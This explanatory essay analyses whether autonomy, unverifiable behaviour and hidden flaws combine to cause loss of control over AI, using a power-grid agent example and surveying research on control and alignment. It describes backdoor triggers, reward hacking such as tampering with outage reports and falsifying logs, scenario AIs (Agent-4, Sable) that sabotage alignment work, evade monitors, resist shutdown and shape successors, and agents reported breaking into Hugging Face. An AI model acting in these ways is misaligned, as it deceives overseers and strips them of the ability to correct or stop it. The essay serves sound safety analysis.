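# Do autonomy, unverifiable behaviour and hidden flaws together lead to loss of control over AI?

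## The argument and its three premises

Loss of control over AI is a class of scenarios in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily bring them back under it. According to one argument, this happens when three conditions hold at once: an AI system acts autonomously, the people responsible for it cannot evaluate what it does, and it contains a serious flaw that nobody has found. Each condition is ordinary on its own. Large programs, for example, have always shipped with undiscovered bugs. The argument depends on the combination, which is also the main source of difficulty, because "these three together lead to loss of control" can mean two different things.

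### What counts as loss of control

The definition of loss of control used here comes from the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which summarises research on general-purpose AI with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international bodies. Loss of control means that one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and that regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The second condition excludes much unintended behaviour, such as that of an early chatbot that told a user it could blackmail and hack them. Bengio and colleagues describe this episode but reserve the term "loss of control" for cases where people cannot simply take control back.

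Loss of control has an active and a passive form. In the active form, AI systems work against human control, for instance by disabling oversight or concealing what they do. In the passive form, people hand over decisions until they can no longer take them back, even if no AI system resists. The House of Lords Library, a UK parliamentary research service, attributes the passive form to pressures on organisations to automate tasks beyond the point where proper oversight is possible. It says the active form can be deliberate, when someone designs a system to be hard to control, or can result from misalignment, when a system pursues objectives its developers or users did not intend.

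*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2025) is an attempt to grade these events by how bad they are. It draws 12 concrete scenarios from a review of 130 works and rates each on severity (how many people it affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun). From this it derives three degrees. A deviation causes some harm or inconvenience but stays below the economic threshold that US agencies use for national-level events. Bounded loss of control does great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain. Strict loss of control is permanent and maximally severe, and the paper describes it as human extinction.

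Bounded and strict events count as catastrophic in this report, but deviations do not. This classification does not fit the first definition perfectly. If AI systems left everyone alive but permanently without a say, regaining control would be impossible, yet humanity would not be extinct. Stix and colleagues exclude human disempowerment from their scope as too uncertain, but it counts as catastrophic here.

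*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) uses the term more broadly, defining control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On that definition, people can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI system gaining it. For example, a blackout that operators cannot end would qualify even if the software that caused it had stopped running, whereas it would not qualify under the definition adopted here because no AI system would still be operating.

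### The three premises on a power grid

Suppose a utility uses an AI agent, a program that uses an AI model and software tools to carry out long tasks, to write and deploy changes to the software running its power grid. That software forecasts demand, sets the output of generators and opens and closes circuit breakers. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example, in which an agent running a grid does not know that a transmission line needs maintenance, overloads it and burns it out, causing an outage.

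The autonomy premise is that the AI system takes consequential actions without a human approving each one. At the utility, a change goes live as soon as it passes the automated tests, without an engineer's sign-off. The premise concerns the system's permissions more than its intelligence. Whatever its ability, an agent satisfies the premise if it may deploy changes, but not if it may only propose them.

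The evaluation premise is that humans, with the tools they have, cannot tell whether the system's actions are good or harmful in time to matter. *IIIc. Superalignment*, a chapter in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays on advanced AI, gives an extreme example in which an AI system writes a million lines of code in a programming language it invented, and a human rater would have no idea whether the code contains security backdoors. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike gave a milder example, saying that people would struggle to evaluate a whole code base written by a language model because it might contain many subtle bugs. Leike hoped to address this with scalable oversight, meaning methods that often use other AI systems to judge work that unaided humans cannot. The phrase "with the tools they have" includes such methods, so if a second AI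 system reliably catches the utility's bad changes, the evaluation premise is false, even if no engineer could have caught them by reading.

"In time to matter" depends on what the action does. Engineers can roll back a bad software change minutes after it goes live, so spotting it late may be good enough, but they can't undo an action that burns out a transmission line.

The hidden-flaw premise is that the system contains an undetected fault that could cause serious harm, despite testing. The fault might be in the agent's underlying model or in the ordinary code around it. Everything that follows depends heavily on the kind of fault.

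### Three kinds of hidden flaw

A bug is any unintended fault in a system, including a harmful tendency learned in training. A backdoor is a fault that somebody planted on purpose to make the system misbehave in response to a chosen trigger. Coding errors and goals acquired in training are both bugs, but they have so little in common that it helps to treat them as separate kinds of flaw, with backdoors as a third.

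An ordinary software bug causes haphazard failures. Say the agent's deployment tool confuses the test copy of the grid software with the live one whenever the clocks change in the middle of a job. The result might be a failed update, a harmless duplicate or a power cut at a substation. Nothing steers the failure towards harm or obstructs the engineers who repair the damage. Shah and colleagues use "mistake" for harm that an AI system causes without realising it. Because no adversary is involved, they expect standard safety engineering, including testing, to work about as well as it does for human mistakes. They also think severe harm is significantly less likely to come from mistakes than from misuse or misalignment. Stix and colleagues are more concerned. They think "pure malfunctions" might still occur occasionally even if researchers solved alignment, and that one of them could set off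 a loss of control. Both can be right, but a haphazard failure needs a lot of bad luck to meet the definition above, because it has to do great damage and the AI system has to keep operating in a way that people cannot reverse.

A backdoor makes an agent misbehave only when it meets a particular trigger. Someone could tamper with the agent's training so that it behaves well until a certain phrase appears in a maintenance ticket, then writes a change that opens breakers across a whole region. Testers who do not know the phrase would see no misbehaviour, and the attacker could time the outage for the coldest week of the year. *AI Integrity* (2026), a paper on backdoors and secret loyalties, therefore recommends AI control, a field of research that tries to detect and block malicious behaviour during deployment, without assuming that a model can be trusted because it passed its tests. However,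 an attacker who can still direct the agent would have terrible power over the grid, but the agent would still be under someone's control. Under the strict definition, a backdoor leads to loss of control only if the attacker cannot call the agent off either.

An agent with an unintended goal may pursue it competently. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. It could still navigate well but had learned the wrong goal, a failure that researchers call goal misgeneralisation. In goal misspecification, the target set for the agent is itself a poor measure of what people want. If the utility trained its agent to minimise reported outages, for example, the agent might rewrite the reporting software so that it registers fewer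 faults. Those changes could be well written and thoroughly tested, and they could continue for months because each one reduces the number of reported outages.

It also matters how far such a goal departs from the assigned task. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, distinguishes failures related to the task from the covert pursuit of an unrelated goal. Barak's impression in July 2026 was that models showed the first kind, which the essay calls "bounded misalignment", and largely not the second. The outage-counting agent is a bounded case. Barak thinks a second AI system can still serve as a monitor in such cases, since the two systems would have no shared agenda to collude over. But Barak also thinks bounded misalignment could do extreme harm in high-stakes settings.

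### The argument, and the two claims inside it

Written out in full, the argument runs:

1. An AI system takes consequential actions without a human approving each one.
2. Humans, with the tools they have, cannot tell whether the system's actions are good or harmful in time to matter.
3. The system contains a fault that could cause serious harm and that testing has not found.
4. If 1, 2 and 3 hold of the same system, in the same use, at the same time, then AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible.
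5. Therefore loss of control occurs.

No one author seems to have combined all three conditions, so the argument is best read as a reconstruction from published parts, most of which combine two of them. Yoshua Bengio's essay *How Rogue AIs may Arise* combines autonomy with missing evaluation, since it locates the danger in an AI system that can act in the world with no human checking whether its actions are acceptable. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) uses much the same pair in its definition, in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous AI. Leike's worry about code combines evaluation with hidden flaws. Stix and colleagues combine autonomy with flaws in describing a "state of vulnerability", in which an AI system has enough capability, resources and permissions that one catalyst, either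 misalignment or a pure malfunction, could trigger a bounded or strict loss-of-control event.

The nearest thing to the full set is *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026), which splits the risk into misaligned motive, harm-enabling capability and monitoring evasion. These overlap with the three conditions without matching them. A misaligned motive is narrower than a hidden flaw, as it leaves out the ordinary software bug. Harm-enabling capability includes autonomy, but also skill at cyberattacks and knowledge relevant to weapons of mass destruction. And monitoring evasion is something the AI system does, whereas the evaluation premise can be true of a system that hides nothing and is merely too complicated to check. (Bengio and colleagues have three factors of their own, which differ again.)

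According to step 4, the three conditions together are sufficient to produce loss of control. People who make the argument often also believe that all three are necessary, but that claim is not among the five steps, and neither claim implies the other. If all three are necessary, preventing any one of them everywhere would prevent loss of control, whereas if they are only sufficient, control might still be lost in some other way.

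Necessary and sufficient conditions are easy to confuse. *What are the minimum conditions for software global catastrophe?* (Wood, 2023), which makes an earlier argument of similar form, lists five conditions: software that can influence the world, has access to means of serious harm, operates in ways people may not understand, can anticipate and counter what people do, and acts too fast or too stealthily for anyone to stop it. "Minimum" suggests that each condition is necessary, but Wood also says they would *give rise* to a catastrophe, which suggests that together they are sufficient. Wood was objecting to people who dismiss the whole concern by denying one precondition, such as the continuation of Moore's Law. That dismissal is valid if the precondition really is necessary. One plausible counterexample is enough to refute a claim of necessity, and a reader of the post, Nikos Helios, offered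 one: a system might not need to anticipate countermeasures if it launched fifty plans at once and people could not stop even one or two of them.

The three conditions here are open to a similar objection. Bengio and colleagues point out that someone could instruct an AI system to undermine human control. Such a system would be working as its instructor wished, with no hidden flaw in the usual sense. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) examines five dimensions of risk, including autonomy, but does not treat them as a checklist, because a system with little autonomy could still assist a harmful user. That example concerns catastrophe in general. A person who misuses an obedient system has not lost control of it, so the example does not show whether autonomy is necessary for loss of control.

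The claim that the three conditions are sufficient has a different weak point: they describe a situation, not an event. The clock-change bug could sit in the utility's deployment tool for ten years without a job ever running at the wrong moment. Or it could black out a city and the operators could switch to manual control by the evening, which would be a serious accident but at most a deviation or a short-lived emergency. Loss of control also requires that the flaw become active, the harm be large and recovery fail. A defender can retreat to the weaker claim that the three conditions make loss of control likely, but the strength of that argument depends on how likely they make it.

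### One system, one use, one time

All three conditions must also hold in the same system at the same time. The utility might have an autonomous agent that adjusts customers' bills, an inscrutable forecasting model whose output an engineer approves every morning, and a chatbot with a backdoor. All three conditions are then true of the company, but the argument applies to none of its systems. Similarly, if an update introduces a flaw in March, testers find it in May, and the agent gains the right to deploy changes in June, the conditions never overlap.

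The flaw must also affect the specific behaviour that people can't verify. If engineers can judge nearly everything the agent does except, say, changes that affect the timing of protective relays, the argument requires a flaw that shows up in those changes. There is some reason to expect that it would. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, warns that when AI agents do alignment research, optimisation pressure concentrates their mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. If training removes the errors that people notice, the ones they miss remain. The same should be true of grid software to the extent that human approval shaped the agent's training, and the second and third conditions would then tend to occur together.

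### Taking away one condition at a time

The first case removes only autonomy. An engineer must approve every change before it goes live, but the agent is still flawed and its code is still unreadable. Approval delays changes, limits how many go through in a day, and gives the utility a person who can refuse them, but it doesn't help the utility tell good changes from bad. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) lists this problem as "fictional human oversight", meaning that review exists formally but reviewers may lack the time, evidence or authority to exercise independent judgment. The autonomy premise can therefore be formally false while an engineer still approves a harmful change. Anyone who holds that autonomy is necessary for loss of control must count a change as approved only if the reviewer was able to evaluate it.

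Restoring evaluation does more because the engineers or their monitors can see that a change is harmful soon enough to stop it, even though the agent still deploys its own changes and still carries the flaw. With most software, they can roll the change back. Changes that could destroy equipment have to be checked before deployment, so the utility would have to give up some speed. It would also need the authority and the means to stop or reverse a harmful change.

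Without the flaw, the agent runs the grid well, unsupervised and in code nobody understands, but nobody can know that the flaw is gone. According to Apollo Research, people would need assurance in advance that no unknown failure modes exist, which no complex technology has ever provided, and a clean record so far does not provide it either. Passive loss of control could still happen without the flaw. After fifteen years of good service, the utility may have no staff left who could write or even follow the software, and no affordable way to run the grid without the agent. The engineers would then be unable to take the work back, even though nothing had malfunctioned.

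## The case that all three conditions will come to hold together

People who expect loss of control over AI mostly think that each of the three conditions helps to bring on the next. In their view, competition leads people to let AI systems act without approval, people hand over the work they are least able to check, and serious faults last longest in unchecked work. If so, the three conditions will occur together more often than they would by chance.

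### Bengio's argument in steps

In his 2023 essay *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio defines a potentially rogue AI as an autonomous system that could behave in ways catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humans. His first hypothesis is that a machine can have human-level intelligence, because brains are biological machines. His second is that a computer able to learn as well as a human would generally surpass humans, because it could copy itself onto many machines, pool what the copies learn and read far faster than any person.

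Bengio then defines an autonomous goal-directed entity as one that sets its own goals and acts on them, where those goals may be steps towards something a human asked for. That asks for more than the autonomy premise, which is only about permissions. Three claims follow:

- People could build a superintelligent system of this kind.
- It would be potentially rogue unless its goals strictly included the well-being of humanity and the biosphere.
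- People could therefore build a potentially rogue AI as soon as they knew the principles behind superintelligence.

Bengio gives the example of an AI system asked to fix climate change. It designs a virus that decimates the human population because the instructions did not make clear what counted as harm.

All of this concerns what could happen, and Bengio concedes that harm need not follow. He argues that researchers do not yet know how to align such systems, though they may learn, and that a slight misalignment may grow as the AI becomes more powerful relative to the people around it. He compares this to corporations. Society wanted useful goods and services from them but gave them a measurable target, profit within the law. As a corporation becomes more powerful, it finds more loopholes, and eventually it lobbies to change the law.

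Bengio relies on human motives to get from "could" to "probably". Somebody might build a rogue AI on purpose, though that route needs no hidden flaw. Armies and companies might also grant systems more autonomy because they find it improves performance. Bengio adds something like natural selection, in which thousands of developers make small changes, copy whatever works best and so drift towards more autonomous systems without anyone choosing to. (Bengio's preferred solution is AI with no agency at all.) The formal steps therefore establish only that rogue AI is possible, and the case that it is likely rests on the informal argument about competition. The numbered claims also include no step about whether people can check the system's work. Superintelligence is supposed to settle that question, which leaves open what happens with systems that are very good but not superintelligent.

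### Russell's two transitions

Gardels, in *AI Has Already Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition*, reports the views of Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, on when control could be lost. He was writing in July 2026, the month OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Russell's "loss-of-control transition" is the point at which AI systems are capable enough to achieve their objectives whether or not people share them, so that "we no longer have a say in what happens". An earlier transition, which is harder to notice, comes when the time left before loss of control is shorter than the time needed to solve the control problem. If dangerous systems were six years away and a solution ten years away, the earlier transition would already have happened, even though every existing system was still manageable.

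According to the essay, most of the people Russell talks to think the earlier transition is behind us. The evidence that it is behind us is what colleagues say in conversation, and the essay's title makes an even bolder claim. Nobody has a good estimate of either length of time.

Russell also explains why companies would carry on regardless. A chief executive who held back the next model until the control problem was solved would lose the investors and then the job, and nothing would improve. Gardels calls this a prisoner's dilemma, which strictly means that each company does better by continuing, whatever the others do. But Russell adds that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have both said they would stop if everyone else agreed to. If they mean it, the situation is easier to resolve than a prisoner's dilemma, because they need only assurance that the others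 will stop, which a government could in principle provide. One chief executive told Russell not to expect governments to act before a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, and regarded such a disaster as the best case.

### A gradual route: *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) turns the same pressures into a month-by-month story. A fictional company, OpenBrain, uses its AI agents to speed up its own research. Agent-1 helps to train Agent-2, and thousands of copies of Agent-2 help to produce Agent-3. Agent-3 no longer has to reason in English. It passes long vectors of numbers, called "neuralese", from one step of thought to the next, and people cannot read them. By June 2027 the company runs 250,000 copies of Agent-3 that write, test and push code on their own. Humans need several days to check one day of Agent-3's work, so Agent-2 does much of the checking.

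The flaw comes from training. OpenBrain can reward honesty only where it can tell honest answers from dishonest ones, so Agent-3 becomes honest about well-defined technical tasks and elsewhere produces whatever looks good. Agent-3 is not plotting anything, and it tries, more or less, to align Agent-4 with the company's written principles. Much like the human staff, it fails because it cannot judge success well enough and because the decision-makers are reluctant to give up performance for safety. Agent-4 develops its own drives, roughly to continue AI research, gain influence and avoid shutdown, and it plans to align Agent-5 to itself.

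OpenBrain then finds evidence against Agent-4. Adding noise to copies of Agent-4 improves their results on some alignment tasks, which suggests that Agent-4 had been putting effort into sabotage, and probes of its internal workings detect reasoning about deception and takeover. The evidence is not proof, and a Chinese rival is two months behind. The scenario then splits into a "race" ending and a "slowdown" ending. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down, but the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, later suggested in *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* that such a system might not "go down without a fight".

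By this point the flaw is only partly hidden, since the safety team has a fair idea of what is wrong. Agent-4 keeps running because nobody can confirm or rule out the problem before the rival catches up.

### An abrupt route: Sable

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describe a faster scenario in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). AI in Context quotes the main passages in *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies and a video retelling*. A company called Galvanic runs its AI system, Sable, on mathematics problems for sixteen hours on 200,000 chips, using a new method that improves its performance as it runs on more machines. Nobody knows beforehand what Sable will be able to do. It produces more than a trillion vectors of thought, which would take a person about 14,000 years to think if each were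 worth one English word.

Galvanic has half a dozen techniques to keep its models from trying to escape, and has validated them all on earlier models. But Sable has so many thoughts about how to think that its reasoning turns into something like a new language, and the alarm that should warn the company does not go off. Sable knows that the next day's training will reinforce whatever thoughts seemed to contribute to its answers, so it repeats the ones it wants its future instances to have. It holds back a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which was still open when the book came out, because solving it would attract attention. Later, copies of Sable break into Galvanic and overwrite the weights of Sable-mini, the smaller model that the company is making from it. The story goes on to a global pandemic and human extinction.

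In *Resources for Part II*, on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares write that the Sable story "isn't a prediction" but one of many routes to the same end. AI in Context's version makes Sable more like a scaled-up language model that reasons in words and runs as many separate copies, to suggest that the danger does not depend on major changes in architecture.

### Whether the danger needs a sudden jump

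Sable's abilities arrive more or less overnight, whereas OpenBrain's agents improve step by step and give people months of warnings. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, a review from September 2025, argues that the case in Yudkowsky and Soares's book fails without a radical discontinuity. They say humanity gets only one try at aligning a superintelligence. Collier replies that if progress is continuous, people can learn from a series of weaker systems and get more than one. The philosopher Will MacAskill makes a similar objection in a passage that appears in *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?*. He allows that AI might go from automating AI research to superintelligence within months or years, but sees no good argument for sudden leaps.

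Defenders first answer that the story contains less of a jump than Collier thinks. Vaniver (2025), in a comment on *More Was Possible*, points out that Sable considers rapid self-improvement but decides against it because it has not solved its own alignment problem. Yudkowsky and Soares say on the book's website, in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, that their argument requires only that AI systems keep improving until they surpass people, at whatever speed. They add that smooth changes can have abrupt effects. For example, a nuclear reaction that would have died out runs away once each fission causes, on average, just over one further fission rather than just under one.

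*AI can suddenly become dangerous despite gradual progress* applies this to reliability. Suppose, for illustration, that a takeover needs ten steps in a row to succeed. At 80% reliability per step the whole plan works about one time in nine, and at 99% it works nine times in ten. The improvement in each step is modest, but the plan goes from a poor bet to a good one. (The sum assumes that the steps are independent and that people do not respond in between, which favours the attacker.)

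*Contra Collier on IABIED* compares controlling AI to deflecting an asteroid, where past spaceflight is relevant experience but there is still only one attempt. People would learn something from a weaker AI system that tried to take over and failed, but they would not have practised on one strong enough to succeed. This seems right, but how worrying a single attempt is depends on how much carries over from the practice runs, which is what Collier and the book's defenders disagree about. The Sable scenario requires that safeguards which held on every earlier model fail, unnoticed, on the first model for which failure is fatal. That is easy to believe after a sixteen-hour leap in capability, but needs some other explanation if progress is gradual.

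In *AI 2027*, people see the warnings and race on. The scenario is also less gradual than it looks, since by September 2027 OpenBrain makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. The best objection is probably that the story depends on unreadable reasoning. If Agent-4 had had to reason in plain English, its overseers might have had proof rather than suspicion. *AI 2027* replies that models could become unreadable in other ways, for example if companies trained the written reasoning to look nice and the models learned to pass messages that seemed harmless to monitors. But it also concedes that if the first systems to automate AI research still reason in mostly faithful English, misalignment will be much easier to notice and the story would be "importantly different and more optimistic". That is a large concession, because it makes the outcome depend on a design choice that companies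 can control. Barak's doubt about covert goals applies to both scenarios.

### How one condition brings on the next

The mechanisms behind the scenarios may hold even if every detail is wrong. The simplest mechanism is competition. If one utility's engineers take a day to approve each software change and a rival's agent deploys changes within minutes, the rival saves money and fixes faults sooner. The careful utility then has to match it or explain its higher bills. *Introducing AI 2027* describes a similar pressure in an arms race that leads the United States and China to cut corners on safety and automate over public objections.

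This argument requires that the gain from dropping approval come quickly and go to whoever drops it, while the harm comes later or falls on others. A utility that must pay for its own blackouts has good reason to keep the engineer. Some critics therefore expect organisations to adopt AI slowly wherever mistakes have serious consequences. The AI Futures Project answers in *AI as profoundly abnormal technology* that people already use it in consequential work. It cites a study in which adoption among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year, and lawyers who had to admit citing cases that did not exist. Those figures measure use rather than autonomy, since a lawyer who files an AI-written brief has approved it. The invented cases suggest that people keep the approval step but stop doing the checking, which is slightly different from what the competition argument predicts.

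Once people delegate work to AI, they have most to gain from delegating what they cannot do themselves. In *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes*, Barnett and Gillen (2024) apply this to large scientific projects such as curing cancer. Nobody can list the steps in advance, so the developers can specify only the outcome, and the AI system has to work around obstacles nobody foresaw. It would do the equivalent of years of human labour, with many chances to take an irreversible step. They note that a system that speeds up research thirtyfold does about 97% of the work, so people would have to notice anything odd from the small part they still do.

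The weak point is the assumption, often false, that work which is hard to do is also hard to check. Barnett and Gillen count a cancer treatment as successful if it removes every cancer cell and leaves the patient otherwise unharmed, and doctors could test that without understanding how the AI system arrived at the treatment. Such a test would miss everything else the system did along the way. The mechanism is therefore strongest where results take years to appear, or where the harm would lie in a by-product that nobody thought to measure. Barnett and Gillen also accept that AI systems can write relatively simple code and be both useful and safe.

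*How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (Christiano, 2023) explains how a lack of understanding could let flaws survive. The less people understand a domain, the more they have to train AI systems by trying an action, measuring the result and rewarding what looks good. This rewards anything that improves the measurement. A system might flatter its raters, write code that exploits their tests, falsify logs, or tamper with a server so that investigators cannot reconstruct what happened. In the extreme case, AI systems could take control from humans and make sure nobody later lowered the score.

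People will catch some of this misbehaviour and train against it. According to Christiano, a system can then avoid punishment either by no longer misbehaving or by misbehaving only where people are unlikely to notice. Christiano does not know which of these training would produce, and puts the chance of outcomes like takeover at "tens of percent" rather than calling them very likely. If correction usually generalises to honest behaviour, unchecked domains are much less dangerous, because a system that learned honesty where people could check would also be honest where they could not. Christiano also expects clear experimental evidence in advance if the problem is real.

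Christiano thinks AI monitors would usually break the chain, because a system that misbehaved alone would face others that opposed it or alerted people. But the most capable systems may come out of similar training with the same flaw. Each would then behave well while it expected the others to stop it, but misbehave once it expected them to join in, much as soldiers do in a coup. A war or some other shock could cause the switch. For this to happen, the monitors would have to share the flaw and judge correctly that the others share it. Monitors with different training, or with no stake in the outcome, would make that less likely.

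The last mechanism is inheritance, which takes different forms in the two scenarios. Agent-3 passes on a flaw because it is not competent enough to remove it, while Agent-4 and Sable try to shape their successors deliberately. Accidental inheritance is easier to believe, since it requires only that AI systems do most of the alignment work and that people cannot test the result independently. Deliberate inheritance requires the AI system to solve, for its own goals, the same problem its developers failed to solve. *AI 2027* acknowledges that this is difficult and supposes that Agent-4 succeeds, whereas Sable puts off improving itself because it can't yet solve the problem. A system in Sable's position might hold back, which would give people more time, or it might go ahead and fail, producing a successor that neither it nor anyone else wanted.

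Good traits could be inherited in the same way. OpenBrain's plan to align Agent-3 and then have it align Agent-4 is not absurd. It fails in the story because Agent-3 is already flawed, the tests are inconclusive and the company goes ahead anyway.

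## The case that one condition can be kept false

If loss of control requires all three conditions, people can prevent it by making AI systems supervised, checkable or free of serious flaws, provided the property they choose holds for every system that could cause a catastrophe. People who take this view disagree about which condition is easiest to keep false, and some of their proposals affect a different condition from the one they seem to target.

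### Limiting what AI systems may do

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform society over decades, as a tool that people control. The essay separates an AI system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change its environment. Rising capability leads to loss of control only if it turns into power. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, people who worry about superintelligence doubt that this can be prevented, so they try to give even an arbitrarily powerful system the right aims. Narayanan and Kapoor instead accept that capability may grow indefinitely and want to stop it from turning into power.

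Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence is that organisations are slow to trust complicated software with important decisions. They compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime or mistreat a child, and found that most relied on simple statistical techniques that were decades old. Complicated models can fail in ways that testing misses. Epic's tool for predicting sepsis seemed accurate when the company validated it, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so during testing its predictions could partly rely on diagnoses doctors had already made. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to require AI systems to work reliably in minor jobs before giving them important ones. They argue that if a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly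 as possible broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down long before putting it in charge of a factory.

They also think competition can reward caution. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo was careful and came out ahead, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Companies race to the bottom when other people pay for the damage from accidents, as happened with steamboat operators and meatpackers, but regulation can end such races by making the companies pay. Their example of this going wrong is social media, where harms are hard to trace to a particular feed, so neither customers nor regulators put much pressure on the companies. The grid agent from the first section is more like the self-driving cars, because people would notice a blackout.

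Strictly speaking, this proposal does not keep the autonomy premise false, because the agent would still act without approval. Narayanan and Kapoor regard human approval of every action as an extreme that either becomes a formality or loses out to a less safe competitor. They would rather limit the available actions. At the utility, the agent would have no access to circuit breakers, the generators would fall back on a fixed schedule if it malfunctioned, and engineers could reverse any change it made. Few of its actions would then be consequential. This is probably safer than approval by an engineer who has stopped reading the changes, but less safe than approval by one who understands them.

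The AI Futures Project rejects both parts of the argument, that advanced AI will spread slowly and that control is enough without alignment. Boaz Barak accepts that AI's economic and social effects will lag well behind its technical abilities, but argues in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) that existing institutions adapt too slowly to make AI safe by default. He notes that aviation took 50 years to cut deaths per passenger-kilometre roughly a hundredfold, even though everyone wanted safe flights.

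More seriously, the restraint applies mainly to customers. Hospitals, carmakers and utilities face regulators and lawsuits, but an AI company that runs its own models internally faces much less outside pressure to limit them. OpenAI was testing its own agents when they broke into Hugging Face. According to *How on earth did OpenAI train a model that is more loyal*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the company had disabled the model's deployment safeguards at the time. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis and acknowledge that the competitive benefits of AI might be large enough to make it an exception to the usual pattern.

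They have since narrowed their position in two ways. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) acknowledges that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt anything. To deal with misuse, they propose resilience, which includes finding and patching vulnerabilities in hospitals and power grids and screening orders for synthetic DNA. They said in the original essay that such defences would also protect against misaligned AI, but they admit that governments have done little to build them. In July 2026, in the talk *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan said that the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, would be one, though he was "not losing sleep" over it. Loss of control in *AI 2027* comes about through recursive self-improvement, so much of the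 disagreement is now about whether recursive self-improvement will happen.

### A system that predicts but does not act

While Narayanan and Kapoor would restrict an agent's permissions, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose building an AI that is not an agent. Their account of dangerous agency has the same form as the three-condition argument. They claim that an AI system is dangerous only if it has intelligence, affordances (ways of acting on the world) and goal-directedness (a preference for some outcomes over others), so removing any one of these would prevent most kinds of loss of control. Their proposed "Scientist AI" keeps the intelligence but has no goals and can only answer questions with probabilities. They remove both goals and most affordances because agency comes in degrees and they want a margin of safety.

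The design has two parts. A world model generates theories that explain the data, and weights each theory by how well it fits and how short it is. Every extra bit of length halves a theory's starting weight, so a theory *T* that takes *L* bits to write down gets the weight

P(T | data) ∝ P(data | T) × 2^(−L)

The second part, an inference machine, answers a question *X* by averaging the predictions of all the theories according to those weights:

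P(Y | X, data) = Σ P(Y | X, T) × P(T | data), summed over every theory *T*

Suppose two equally good theories describe an ageing transformer, and one predicts that a planned change will destroy it while the other predicts no damage. The Scientist AI should report a 50% chance of damage, whereas a network trained in the usual way may settle on one theory and be confidently wrong. The Scientist AI also gives less weight to longer theories, which should discourage hidden agendas. Ten extra bits of instructions make a theory 1,024 times less likely, and an elaborate plan would need many more than ten. The system keeps no memory between questions, and it treats "someone wrote this" and "this is true" as separate claims so that it does not simply learn to repeat what people say.

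Bengio and colleagues do not expect everyone to give up agents, so they also propose using the Scientist AI as a guardrail. When the utility's agent proposes a change, the guardrail would generate plausible interpretations of the safety rules, estimate the probability that the change breaks at least one of them, and block the change if the probability exceeds a threshold. Used this way, the Scientist AI targets the evaluation premise, by giving the utility a tool that can distinguish harmful changes from good ones. It no longer keeps the autonomy premise false, because the agent still acts without a human approving each change.

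The stand-alone version would be easy to turn back into an agent. A user could ask what an agent would do to reach some goal, carry out the answer, report what happened and ask again. The competitive pressures described in the previous section give companies and armies a reason to do this. The paper accepts this problem and suggests that a second copy of the system could refuse dangerous questions, but it says that technical measures will not be enough without laws and treaties.

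Predictions alone can also affect the world. A forecast can influence an election, for example. If any of several forecasts would come true once published, a system that picks one is in effect choosing the winner. Bengio and colleagues would ask for predictions about a hypothetical world in which the answer has no influence. This seems a reasonable fix for elections, but they caution that a hypothetical that contradicts the system's data has no well-defined answer, which would let a hidden agent choose one.

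A different weakness of the guardrail is that nobody has built the full version. Its guarantees hold only as computing power grows without limit, and researchers have tried the underlying methods only on short theories in particular domains. The short-term plan is to adapt an existing language model, which would bring back some of the risks the design is meant to avoid. A capable agent with a bad aim would also have reason to look for actions that the guardrail wrongly approves. The paper therefore requires the guardrail to be at least as capable as the agent, which is hard to achieve while companies put most of their effort into agents.

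### Monitors that do not collude

In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Barak bases his hopes on current AI models, whose misalignment he calls bounded because their failures stay related to the task. A model may exploit a loophole in its instructions or, to finish the task, break a rule the user obviously wanted it to keep. On this view, an agent and its monitor may each fail, but they have no common agenda that would lead them to collude.

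This makes extra monitoring worthwhile. Suppose a monitor misses 30% of the harmful changes at the utility. Three such monitors would miss fewer than 3% if their mistakes were independent, but adding monitors would not help if they all colluded with the agent. People who fear scheming often want a weaker, more trusted model to watch a stronger one. Barak thinks this is unnecessary if misalignment is bounded, and would allow monitors stronger than the agent, for example by giving them more computing time. That would help the utility a great deal, since a stronger model is more likely to understand changes that no engineer can follow.

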